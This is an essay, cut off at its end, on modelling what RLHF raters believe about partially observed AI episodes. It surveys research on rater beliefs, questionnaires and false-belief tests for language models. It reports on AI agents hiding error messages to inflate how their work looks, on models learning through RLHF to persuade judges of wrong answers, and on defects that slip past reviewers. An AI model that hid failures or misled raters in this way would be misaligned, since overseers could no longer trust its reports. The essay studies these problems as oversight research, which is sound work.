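# Can language models predict what a specific rater believed when labeling an episode?

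## What a rater believes and why it matters for the learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. Developers use it when they can recognize good behavior but cannot write down a formula for it. A person, the rater, judges what the system did. A second program learns to predict such judgments, and its predictions guide the system's training. Raters often see only part of what the system did, or misread the part they see, so they judge what they believe happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modeling those beliefs so that training can attribute a judgment to the behavior the rater believed occurred. A language model might be able to predict these beliefs. Nobody appears to have tested one directly against a single rater's recorded beliefs about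 an AI system's work, so the evidence comes from related experiments.

The problem appeared in the earliest work on the method. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray described a simulated robot whose task was to grasp objects. Raters watching on video approved when the robot put its hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The raters wanted the same thing before and after the fix, but the lines changed what they believed the robot was doing.

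### From judgments to a reward

An episode is one complete run of an AI system on a task, including any steps the rater doesn't see. The observation is the part the rater sees. In the 2017 system, the agent began by acting at random. A rater watched two video clips and chose the one closer to the goal, such as a backflip. The program then fitted a reward function, a rule that assigns points to behavior, to the rater's choices so far. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error to earn more points, adjusted the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The program then showed the rater more pairs of clips, chosen because their ranking was uncertain, and the cycle repeated.

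One person trained an agent to do a backflip by making about 900 choices in less than an hour, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The learned rule therefore scored nearly all of the behavior that shaped the final policy, without a person looking at it. This makes the method attractive, but it is also why a systematic misreading by raters matters more than a few bad labels would suggest, because the learned rule applies the misreading to all the behavior that nobody checks.

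The same scheme now trains language models. The learned rule, or reward model, is usually a neural network, and the preference data are records of which of two episodes a rater preferred. A chatbot episode can be as short as a question and an answer, so a rater can read all of it. Episodes from agents that use tools can be much longer. *Transect* (2026) puts the output of long agent evaluations at millions and sometimes billions of tokens (word fragments). It lists discarded strategies, unexpected behaviors and attempts to game the evaluation among the things that a final score obscures. In *LH-Bench* (2026), annotators compared user interfaces that two agents had built from the same design. They saw the finished screens side by side, with the original design for reference. This is a sensible way to judge an interface, but it would be a poor way to find out whether an agent had deleted files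 while building it.

### What one label mixes together

A preference label is a single bit, but it depends on at least four things: what happened in the episode, what the rater saw, what the rater believed had happened, and what the rater values. In the robot case, the hand was in front of the ball, and the video showed the two overlapping. The raters valued grasping and believed the hand had closed on the ball, so they approved. A reward model should learn only what the raters value, but ordinary training links their approval to what actually happened, so the model learns to reward a hand in front of a ball.

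Lang and Forré retell the case to show what a developer could do instead. If the developer knows that the rater believed the robot had grasped the ball, the approval is good evidence that the rater wants the robot to grasp the ball, and training can reward grasping from then on. The label correctly reflects what the rater wants, even though the robot didn't grasp the ball in the labeled episode.

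Raters can form false beliefs about an episode even when they can see everything relevant. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, on questions about texts and on programming problems. After training on human feedback, the models were no better at the tasks but were better at convincing the judges. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming ones. These raters had the answers in front of them but too little time to check them. A belief predictor (a language model that estimates what a given rater believed) would have to account for this kind of error as well as errors caused by missing footage. Knowing which files or frames the rater opened would help but would not be enough.

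### The standard choice model and the belief-based one

To learn values from choices, a program needs an assumption about how values produce choices. The usual one scores each episode by its return G, the total value of the episode by the rater's own values, and says that the rater prefers episode A to episode B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β · ( G(A) − G(B) ) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The number β sets how closely the rater's choices follow values. When β is near zero, the rater picks each episode about half the time, and when β is large, the rater almost always picks the better one. With β at 1, the rater has a 73% chance of picking the better episode if its return is one point higher, and an 88% chance if it is two points higher.

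The formula is useful because it also lets us infer returns from preferences. If a rater prefers A to B 73% of the time, A's return must be one point higher than B's. With enough comparisons, a program can recover every return up to a constant added to all of them, and that constant doesn't affect which policy is best. This guarantee assumes the rater saw both episodes in full.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, dropped that assumption and kept the rest. Their rater receives an observation o and forms a belief B, a set of probabilities over the episodes that might lie behind it. The rater then compares expected returns, each being the average of the returns of the possible episodes, weighted by how probable the rater thinks they are:

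P(o preferred to o′) = σ( β · ( E_B[G | o] − E_B[G | o′] ) )

The belief can be any set of probabilities that sum to one, even if it is inaccurate or poorly reasoned. If the rater sees everything and understands it, the formula reduces to the standard one.

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not choose by either formula. They regard the assumption as optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad as those in their model. Another simplification seems more serious for predicting beliefs. The model assumes that a rater has a probability for every possible sequence of events on a computer, but nobody has these. Lang and Forré therefore describe a belief as a list of features, such as "the ball was grasped", and how strongly the rater thinks each is present. A language model could plausibly estimate a list of that size.

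Suppose a rater chooses according to the belief-based formula, but the training program is based on the standard one. If each episode always produces the same observation, the program recovers the return as it looks to the rater, and training then improves how well the agent appears to perform. The exception is a rater who knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about its consequences. Such a rater would be right on average even without observing the episode, so apparent and true value would be equal, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

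### An agent that hides its error messages

In their main example, an agent has to install graphics-card drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on such cards. The CUDA installation may fail. The agent can run it normally, which logs any error, or add an instruction that discards error messages. It can also stop after installing the drivers. The rater sees only the log.

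The drivers earn 1 point, a working CUDA installation earns another 10, and a failed one loses 5. Hiding a failure loses a further r points, because the rater may dislike concealment for its own sake. In the table, r is 1. When the rater sees a log that mentions only the drivers, q is the probability they assign to the agent having hidden a failure.

| What happened after the drivers went in | What the log shows | True return | Return as it looks to the rater |
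| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA installed | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | One success | −5 | 1 − 6q |
| Agent stopped | One success | 1 | 1 − 6q |

The last two episodes leave the same log, so a rater gives them the same score, which depends on q. A rater who thinks the two explanations equally likely values the quiet log at −2, two points better than a visible error, although the hidden failure is one point worse than the visible error. With β at 1, this rater prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 88% of the time, compared with 27% for a rater who saw everything.

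Hiding a failure looks better than showing it whenever q is below 5 / (5 + r). For r = 1 the threshold is five sixths, so a rater has to be more than about 83% sure of a cover-up before the feedback stops favoring cover-ups. If the rater has no particular dislike of concealment (r = 0), the threshold is 1, and any doubt is enough for the feedback to favor hiding the failure. Moderate suspicion doesn't prevent this in either case, which I suspect would surprise most people.

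Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and q is one half. Under these scores, installing with normal logging is worth 3.5 points on average and looks to the rater like 3.5. Installing with errors suppressed is worth 3.0 but looks like 4.5, so ordinary training picks suppression. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater, fitting a reward model to its choice probabilities and computing the best policy for that reward. The best policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. No human rater took part, so the experiment confirms the algebra but doesn't measure how suspicious real people are.

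A more suspicious rater can also lead training to the wrong choice. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the drivers, and the rater is 90% sure that a quiet log conceals a failure. Stopping is worth 1 point, but the rater scores it at −4.4. Attempting the installation with any errors left visible is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater scores it correctly. Training therefore favors the attempt, even though it will probably fail, because its average score is higher than the score the rater gives to stopping.

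In a companion example, a quiet log can instead mean success, because the normal installer reports only errors. The agent installs Python and then NumPy, a numerical library. The rater dislikes long logs, and the best policy is to install quietly. Suppose the success rate is one half, the penalty for a long log is one point, and two raters with the same values read the same output. If the rater is 90% confident that silence means success, the trained agent skips NumPy. If the rater is only 10% confident, the agent installs NumPy with a long log the rater did not want.

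### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues give these two failures exact definitions. An episode's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, and zero if it does not. Its underestimation error is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent one, and again zero otherwise. Averaging over the episodes that a policy produces gives the policy's errors. The definitions then compare a policy with a reference policy, here the one that is truly best:

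- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and a higher apparent value.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, and a lower true value.

Suppressing the error messages is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation of 1.5 points in the first case above. Running the visible installation that is bound to fail is overjustification, because it gives up 3.5 points of true value to remove an underestimation of 5.4 points. Neither definition requires intent. An agent can inflate its apparent performance without representing the rater if training has favored actions that leave a good impression.

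The theorem that connects deceptive inflation and overjustification assumes that each episode fully determines what the rater observes. Suppose one policy is best by true value but not by apparent value, and a second is best by apparent value but not by true value. Relative to the first policy, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Ordinary RLHF selects policies that are best by apparent value if it has unlimited comparisons from a rater who follows the belief-based formula. The result extends to direct preference optimization, a variant that trains on preference data without a separate reward model.

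The theorem does not settle whether accounting for raters' beliefs is worth the effort, because it does not give the size of the loss, which may be trivial. It also does not apply when the policy that looks best is truly best, which may be the normal situation for many short tasks. It does show that more labels of the same kind will not help, since it already assumes an unlimited supply. The developer has to change what raters see or account for what they believe. Accounting for beliefs has limits too, because even exactly known beliefs can leave some returns undetermined, and predicted beliefs will contain errors that carry over into the reward.

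### The question a belief predictor has to answer

A belief predictor has to assign a probability to each belief the rater might have held, given the observation, the rater's record and perhaps the label. The rater's belief includes a degree of confidence, such as being 90% sure that the agent hid an error. The predictor must therefore estimate how likely it is that this particular rater was 90% sure, rather than 10% sure or unaware of the possibility.

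Preference datasets offer little information for predicting what a rater believed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that the available datasets typically include the prompt, the candidate responses and the label, often with a timestamp and only unreliably with a rater identifier. Work history and time on task are usually missing. The paper is about tired or distressed raters, but its list of fields also applies here, and none of them records what the rater thought had happened.

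The label gives some evidence about what the rater believed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a belief after seeing the label is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the chance that a rater with that belief would give that label. In the CUDA log example, suppose β is 1, the rater is equally likely to be trusting (q = 0.1) or suspicious (q = 0.9), and the rater prefers the quiet log to the visible error. If the penalty for concealment, r, is 1, the probability that the rater is trusting rises from 50% to 71%. With no penalty it rises only to 61%, and with a penalty of 5 it rises to 98%. What we can conclude about the belief therefore depends on r, which reward learning was supposed to estimate.

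Raters with different beliefs and values can also give the same labels. Suppose one rater assigns a 60% probability to a hidden failure and does not mind concealment, another assigns 50% and minds concealment by 1 point, and a third assigns 30% and minds it by 5. All three value the quiet log at −2 and prefer it to a visible error 88% of the time. A model could predict their labels on this comparison perfectly without identifying which rater gave them. The difference between the raters is large for training, because the true return of a hidden failure is −4 for the first and −9 for the third. A developer could distinguish them by showing each rater a full episode, including the concealed error, and asking for a comparison, but that requires new data.

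In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey how economists and machine-learning researchers infer motives from behavior, and find that both fields face the same obstacle, because many reward functions can account for the same behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) goes further and argues that values cannot be inferred from behavior at all without assumptions about how the person turns values into actions. A belief predictor needs such assumptions, or evidence about beliefs from somewhere other than the rater's choices.

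Raters' beliefs about things other than what happened in the episode also affect their labels. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a rater who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares two unfinished routes across a grid. Two raters who agree about the moves they saw will prefer different routes if one thinks that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right and the other thinks the left edge is a dead end. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which priming people about an agent's capabilities significantly changed which behavior they preferred. A surprising label may therefore come from a mistaken expectation about what the agent would do next, and a program that attributes every surprising label to a misread episode will infer misreadings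 that didn't happen.

Accurate label predictions are not enough to establish what raters believed, even across a large group. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a painting for which a model predicts contentment and sadness at 50% each. Half the viewers may be firmly content and half firmly sad, or every viewer may be torn, and the prediction is equally accurate in both cases. Similarly, an even split on the quiet log could mean that raters are confident but disagree, or that none of them can tell. Li and colleagues trained a model to list the beliefs in a population, how common each is, and how the people who hold it choose. They use "belief" to mean a way of reading a question, which is broader than a belief about an episode. Their model also estimates shares of a population, whereas a belief predictor must estimate one person's state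 of mind.

The real opinion surveys and safety ratings did not record the beliefs behind the answers, so the model could be tested only on whether its predicted choices matched the observed ones. To test whether it could recover beliefs, it was given choices from artificial raters who each followed one of four fixed rules, such as picking the red object or the leftmost one, and it sorted those choices by rule almost perfectly. Running the same test on real raters requires a record of what each of them believed when labeling.

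## Recording what raters actually believed

The obvious way to record raters' beliefs is to ask them, right after they label, what happened in the episode and how sure they are. A developer can also ask for the reasons behind the label, log which parts of the episode the rater read, or include episodes whose hidden facts the developer already knows. Each method misses information that another captures, and some change the judgment they are supposed to record.

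### Questions about facts

In 2024, Wen and colleagues recorded something close to a belief by asking raters how confident they were that a model's answer was correct (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). The researchers already knew the right answers. The raters, 35 readers and 10 engineering and computer science students, judged outputs produced before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. The reward in one reading setting came from a model trained on human judgments of similar arguments, and in the other from a model trained on general chatbot preferences.

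| Setting | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The reading task had two possible answers, so a rater who guessed would have been wrong half the time. After task-specific training, the raters were wrong more often than that. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

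ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* also challenges these results. It reports that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the reading examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model never saw the story at all. A model trained this way could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to persuade. When the critics fixed these problems in the general-reward reading setting and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but they did not repeat the human study. The error rates still show how people judged persuasive wrong answers, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers.

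Under the payment scheme Wen and colleagues used, raters could expect to earn the most by claiming certainty, whatever they believed. A programmer earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75%, $2 for "unsure", $2 for a wrong verdict at 75% and $1 for a wrong one at full confidence. A rater with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% and $2 from answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities. Recording beliefs requires a scoring rule that pays the most, on average, for reporting an honest probability.

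Asking whether an answer is correct is also too coarse for long episodes, where a developer has to know which events the rater thought had occurred. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions at about the right level of detail. They took full logs of coding agents working on 37 tasks, picked out single facts such as a failed attempt or a remaining risk, and turned these into 4,799 questions. They kept a question only if the full log at least partly answered it and the task description alone did not fully answer it. Language models answering the questions scored 92.7% with the full log, 73.6% with everything that had appeared on the terminal screen, and 52.0% with only the agent's own reports. These scores measure how much each view makes it possible to know, and a person would probably take in less.

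The same procedure would give a developer a list of facts to ask raters about, but the questions can reveal those facts. In one log, a coding agent noticed that some users who changed their password and then returned on another device could get a server error instead of a normal logout, but it left this out of its reports. A rater who saw only the reports would have no belief about this error, and the question "What goes wrong when a user changes their password?" would create one. It helps to word questions neutrally and mix in questions about events that never happened.

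Raters also need a way to answer that they had not thought about something, which is different from thinking it 50% likely. In the CUDA example, a rater who never considered a hidden failure values the quiet log at 1 point, while a rater who considered it and could not decide values it at −2. If both have to enter a number, both may well enter 50.

The wording of the question also affects whose opinion the rater gives. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that "Which best fits company policy?" invites annotators to extend the developer's judgment, whereas other wordings elicit what the annotators themselves know. Coyne adds that checking annotators against the developer's own answers suits the first role. A record of beliefs needs the rater's own view, including any mistakes. If raters expect to be graded, they may guess what the developer knows or check more carefully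 than usual, which would remove their ordinary misreadings from the data. Scoring rules also have this side effect because they reward accuracy as well as honesty, so the stakes should probably be small.

### Reasons given after the choice

A written reason can reveal a belief that no prepared question covers. If a rater writes "it picked up the ball", the developer learns something they could not learn from a label. A predictor can also use these explanations as input, but they have a serious weakness as a record of what the rater believed while choosing.

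Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot responses. After some of the choices, the next page showed the response they had selected and asked them to justify the choice. On four of each person's 20 trials, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants did not point out the swap in 91% of the 200 swapped trials, and many defended the response they had rejected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then saw the other response, which describes Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate. Justifications on undetected swaps were no shorter or slower to write than those for responses participants had actually chosen.

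The 91% probably overstates how many swaps went unnoticed. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the justification explicitly mentioned it, but 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, several of them only in a questionnaire at the end. Some justifications also matched the response the participant had actually chosen, so some memory of the original choice survived. The experiment does show that people can give a fluent, confident reason for either choice, so a developer can't use the quality of a reason to check whether it was the real one. It doesn't show that people invent reasons for choices they did make.

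Asking for a reason may also change what the rater thinks next. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people chose between faces, were shown the face they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and defended that choice. They then carried the swapped preference into later choices. If a rater justifies a label and then reports a belief, the belief may have shifted to fit the justification. It is safer to ask about events first and reasons last.

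### Tracking what the rater read

Logging what raters look at requires no questions, so it can't suggest an answer to them. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred all the text in a preference task and let raters reveal it by moving the mouse. The study had 300 raters, and three of them judged each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses. The program recorded which words each rater uncovered and for how long.

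Raters spent at least 160 milliseconds on only about 55% of the words in the responses. Even careful readers would rarely reach full coverage, because people pass quickly over words like "the". Raters skipped more words toward the ends of responses, and more in the response they rejected (21.7 words on average) than in the one they chose (15.6). Many seem to have decided partway through. If raters read agent logs in the same way, they would be most likely to miss error messages near the end of the log for the episode they already disliked, though nobody has tested this.

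A reading log is most useful for ruling beliefs out. If the rater never uncovered the line that reports a failed installation, that line did not inform the rater's belief. The log is much less informative about text the rater did uncover. In 54% of trials, raters returned to a section they had already read, and those who did so agreed with one another more often. Raters who went back and forth between the two responses agreed less often. Either habit could reflect care or doubt. Pairs of raters who disagreed read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for pairs who agreed.

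In a pilot, seven of the 20 people who commented on the mouse tracking complained about it, mainly because it slowed them down. For agent episodes, recording which files the rater opened and how far they scrolled would be less precise but would not interfere with their reading.

### Episodes with known hidden facts

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows why a record of what raters looked at isn't enough to establish what they believed. The study gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent and tracked their gaze, heart rate, mouse and keyboard. The agent produced correct code on some tasks, and on others it introduced a defect that either passed the automatic checks or made them fail. Participants readily recognized faulty work when the checks failed, but they often missed defects that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident.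 Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. A gaze log would show only that this second group had looked at the evidence.

Planted defects are useful for testing a predictor because most beliefs about ordinary episodes are probably true. Suppose raters are right about 90% of the facts they are asked about. A program that ignores the rater and reports what happened would then match 90% of the recorded beliefs, and a developer might mistake it for a good belief predictor. On silent defects that most raters miss, the same program would be wrong about what most raters believed.

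A developer who plants a defect in code knows it is there, but still has to ask raters what they believed about it. A rater who approves the code may have missed the defect, or may have noticed it and thought it unimportant.

Raters may also become more suspicious once they find a planted defect, and suspicion is one of the things the developer wants to measure. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one person recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking. Planted defects should therefore be rare, and the obvious ones should come late in a session.

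Some of these episodes may soon be created for other reasons. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws in their agents' work and publish the share that gets past both AI monitors and human reviewers. According to the paper, less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. Adding a few questions about reviewers' beliefs to such a test would take little extra work.

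Developers can also find mistaken beliefs without planting anything, by rechecking episodes that people have already labeled. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert reviewed 30 of the better-looking episodes from AgentRewardBench, a benchmark with human labels, and judged 8 to be false positives. In one, the task was to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent found a mobile screenshot. A person could easily pass that as a success. But the original raters are usually unavailable by the time of such a review, so the developer learns that they were wrong but not what they believed.

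### Beliefs about what the agent can do

A belief record also has to separate what raters think happened from what they think the agent is capable of. Dandekar and colleagues study beliefs about capability, using the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge on a route the rater approved.

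Their choice model compares the quality of the actions in each clip:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β · ( D(A) − D(B) ) )

D adds up the advantages of the actions in a clip. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent would typically do in the same situation, counting everything that follows. What follows depends on how well the agent acts later, and the model assumes it acts as the rater imagines. An earlier version of the formula assumed that raters always imagine a perfect agent. Each later step counts for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

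Dandekar and colleagues define an ideal belief as one that would lead to the best trained agent, given the comparisons available. If a rater's value for one action in one situation differs from the ideal by δ, they prove that the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ) in expected return. With γ at 0.9, an error of one point reduces expected return by at most 10 points. If the rater makes several such errors, δ is the largest of them. A tighter version weights each error by how often the trained agent reaches that situation, so errors matter more in situations it reaches often.

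The basic proof assumes one-step clips, raters who never choose at random, and an agent that obeys every preference and learns each situation separately. Dandekar and colleagues extend the proof to noisy choices, but rely on experiments for agents that generalize between situations, as neural networks do. They do not propose computing the ideal belief in practice.

They tested the idea in simulation on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares worth −200. The agent took a random action some fraction of the time, and the simulated rater's assumption about that fraction could be right or wrong. The table shows the average return after training, with the best result for each agent in bold.

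| Random actions the rater assumed | Agent at 0% | Agent at 10% | Agent at 30% | Agent at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

A correct belief about how often the agent acted randomly gave the best result for three of the four agents. The exception was the agent that acted randomly 10% of the time, where the result was better when the rater assumed it never did. Larger errors were not always worse. For the agent that acted randomly 50% of the time, a rater who assumed 10% gave a worse result than one who assumed it never acted randomly. The pattern is too irregular to support a rule that each improvement in a rater's beliefs improves the agent.

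In the human study, participants compared 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. For every pair, participants gave a preference, a confidence rating and a reason. Of 259 people, 146 passed the attention checks. The researchers then randomly dropped a few to equalize the groups, leaving 46 in each.

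People who had seen the car crash gave more cautious preferences than those who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If there were no ties, this would mean that the person who saw the crash was more cautious in about 66% of all possible pairings between the two groups. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

Dandekar and colleagues analyzed only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. They defend this as a filter for inattention, since low confidence on such platforms often reflects rushed answers. But the video may also have changed which answers people felt sure about. If so, the filter kept a different kind of answer in each group, which could explain some of the measured effect. This filter cannot be used for a belief record, which has to include uncertain beliefs.

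To check that the videos had changed beliefs, the researchers asked raters which skills the car still needed to learn and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 10 for safety. Scores were lower after the crash video. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the videos affected opinions of this particular car.

All participants could see both clips in full, so the study provides no evidence on mistaken beliefs about what happened in an episode. It does suggest that a questionnaire should ask separately about the agent's future performance.

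### Raters who change from day to day

A rater can also give different labels to the same episode at different times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit framework for long-lasting strain on raters, for instance from labeling violent or distressing material. If a fraction f of labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises their chance of preferring a kind of response by d, the overall preference for it shifts by f × d. For example, if 20% of labels come from strained raters and strain raises that chance by 15 percentage points, the overall preference rises by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the shift.

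They predict that the longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they will favor responses that offer unconditional emotional validation. This remains a hypothesis, because they have no rater data and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation. The hypothesis still matters for belief records, because a strained rater may read less and form a different belief, or may form the same belief and want something different. Both cases could produce the same labels, but asking raters about their beliefs early and late in a shift would help distinguish them.

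The framework uses session length, gaps between judgments and the recent share of sensitive prompts as proxies for a rater's state when nobody can measure it directly. In the framework, raters who work under the same conditions are also not independent sources. In its example, 1,000 raters in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each team, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Teams that share instructions could similarly share misreadings.

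Day-to-day variation in a rater's answers also limits how well any predictor can do. Researchers usually estimate this limit, called the test-retest ceiling, by asking the same person the same question twice and measuring how often the two answers match. If a rater agrees with their own earlier answers 80% of the time, a predictor that matches 76% of them is close to the ceiling.

The ceiling is a practical limit that a predictor can exceed. Suppose a rater would say "the agent hid an error" with probability 0.8 each time, independently. Two of the rater's answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², so the retest ceiling is 68%. A predictor that always gives the more likely answer is right 80% of the time. It scores higher because its guess stays the same and only the rater's answer varies, while both answers vary in a retest.

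Measuring the ceiling for beliefs about episodes is difficult because it requires testing raters twice. If the second test comes soon, raters remember their first answers and the measured ceiling is too high. If the developer reveals the hidden facts between tests, the second answer is unusable. A retest also counts a belief caused by a one-off slip as noise, even though the rater really held that belief and it shaped the label. A predictor with access to the reading log might correctly infer that the rater skipped a line that time, and so legitimately exceed the ceiling.

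Nobody appears to have published a test-retest figure for raters' beliefs about an AI episode. Figures for agreement between different people are easier to find. Participants matched the existing labels in a well-known chatbot preference dataset 59% of the time in de Langis and colleagues' study and 56% in Wu's. But these figures mix differences between people with inconsistency within each person, so they can't serve as the ceiling on how accurately a model could predict one rater's beliefs.

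### A specimen questionnaire

Suppose a rater compares two attempts to install CUDA and prefers episode A, where only the drivers appear in the log, to episode B, where the log shows an error. The logs then disappear from the screen, and the rater answers questions one at a time, without being able to go back. The log for A reappears only for question 5.

| | Question | Form of answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
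| 1 | What did the agent do in episode A? | Two or three sentences |
| 2 | When you chose, had you thought about whether the agent tried to install CUDA in A? | Yes, no, can't remember |
| 3 | When you chose, how likely did each of these seem in A: CUDA installed, the agent tried and failed, the agent did not try? | Three percentages that add up to 100, or "had not thought about it" |
| 4 | How likely did it seem that the drivers installed correctly in A? That the agent restarted the computer? | Two separate percentages, or "had not thought about it" |
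| 5 | Which lines of the log did you rely on? | Highlighted lines, or none |
| 6 | If this agent did the same job on another computer, how likely would it be to get CUDA working? | A percentage |
| 7 | Suppose the agent in A had tried to install CUDA, failed, and kept the error out of the log. Would you choose A or B? | A or B, with a percentage for confidence |

The open question comes first because every later question suggests something to the rater. The second percentage in Question 3 is the q of the CUDA example. The question doesn't mention hiding, but a failure that left no error in this log must have been hidden. Raters who enter 0, 30 and 70 have a q of 0.3 and, if they subtract one point for concealment, value the quiet log at −0.8. Question 4 pairs an event that the log reports with one that never happened, to catch raters who weren't paying attention or who agree to anything.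 Question 6 separates expectations about the agent from beliefs about this episode. Question 7 gives evidence about values because raters choose again with the belief fixed. Raters also learn from it that agents may hide errors, so it belongs at the end of a session.

Raters may read an episode differently when they know questions are coming, so a random half of the raters should label the same episodes without a questionnaire. If the two halves give different labels, the questions have changed the judgments. When labels are split about evenly, detecting a ten-percentage-point difference between the halves takes about 400 independent labels in each half by the usual statistical standards, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 1,600.

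## Whether language models can track what someone with less information believes

A questionnaire covers only the raters who fill it in. For other raters, a belief predictor has to infer what they believed from what they saw, without using facts that only the developer has. Psychologists have tested this ability in children since the 1980s as part of theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person knows, believes or wants. Their main tool is the false-belief test, and researchers now give versions of it to language models.

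In the best-known version of the false-belief test, Sally puts a toy on a bed and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne hides the toy under the bed. The child has to say where Sally will look first when she comes back. The right answer is on the bed, because Sally didn't see the move. Children younger than about four and a half tend to choose the toy's real location, according to *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025).

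A model may have information that the rater lacked. In the CUDA example, the full log records the hidden failure, but the rater saw an extract that mentions only the drivers. A model that has the full log is like the child who watched Anne, and the rater is like Sally. If the model answers that the rater believed the installation had failed, it makes the same mistake as young children who assume Sally knows what they know.

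In a false-belief test, Sally has one obvious belief, but a rater looking at the quiet log might be 10% or 90% sure that there was a failure that the log doesn't show. These tests measure whether a model keeps facts the person doesn't know out of its answer, not whether it can tell a trusting rater from a suspicious one. A model could therefore pass all of them and still be badly wrong about a rater's confidence.

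### The early dispute

Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that language models could pass false-belief tests. Tomer Ullman showed the same year that small changes to the stories made GPT-3.5 fail. Keller and Eisenmann describe one of these changes in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). In the standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the label had fooled them. Kosinski's published study (2024) used forty newly written stories, and GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do.

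Pi and colleagues (2025) traced many of the errors on Ullman's stories to gaps in knowledge about the world. When they spelled out that people can see through a transparent bag, many of the errors disappeared. A predictor reading agent logs similarly needs to know what a particular rater would understand from each line. For example, if the extract includes a command that discards error messages, an experienced programmer will realize that it could hide a failure, but another rater may not recognize the command.

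### Newer tests

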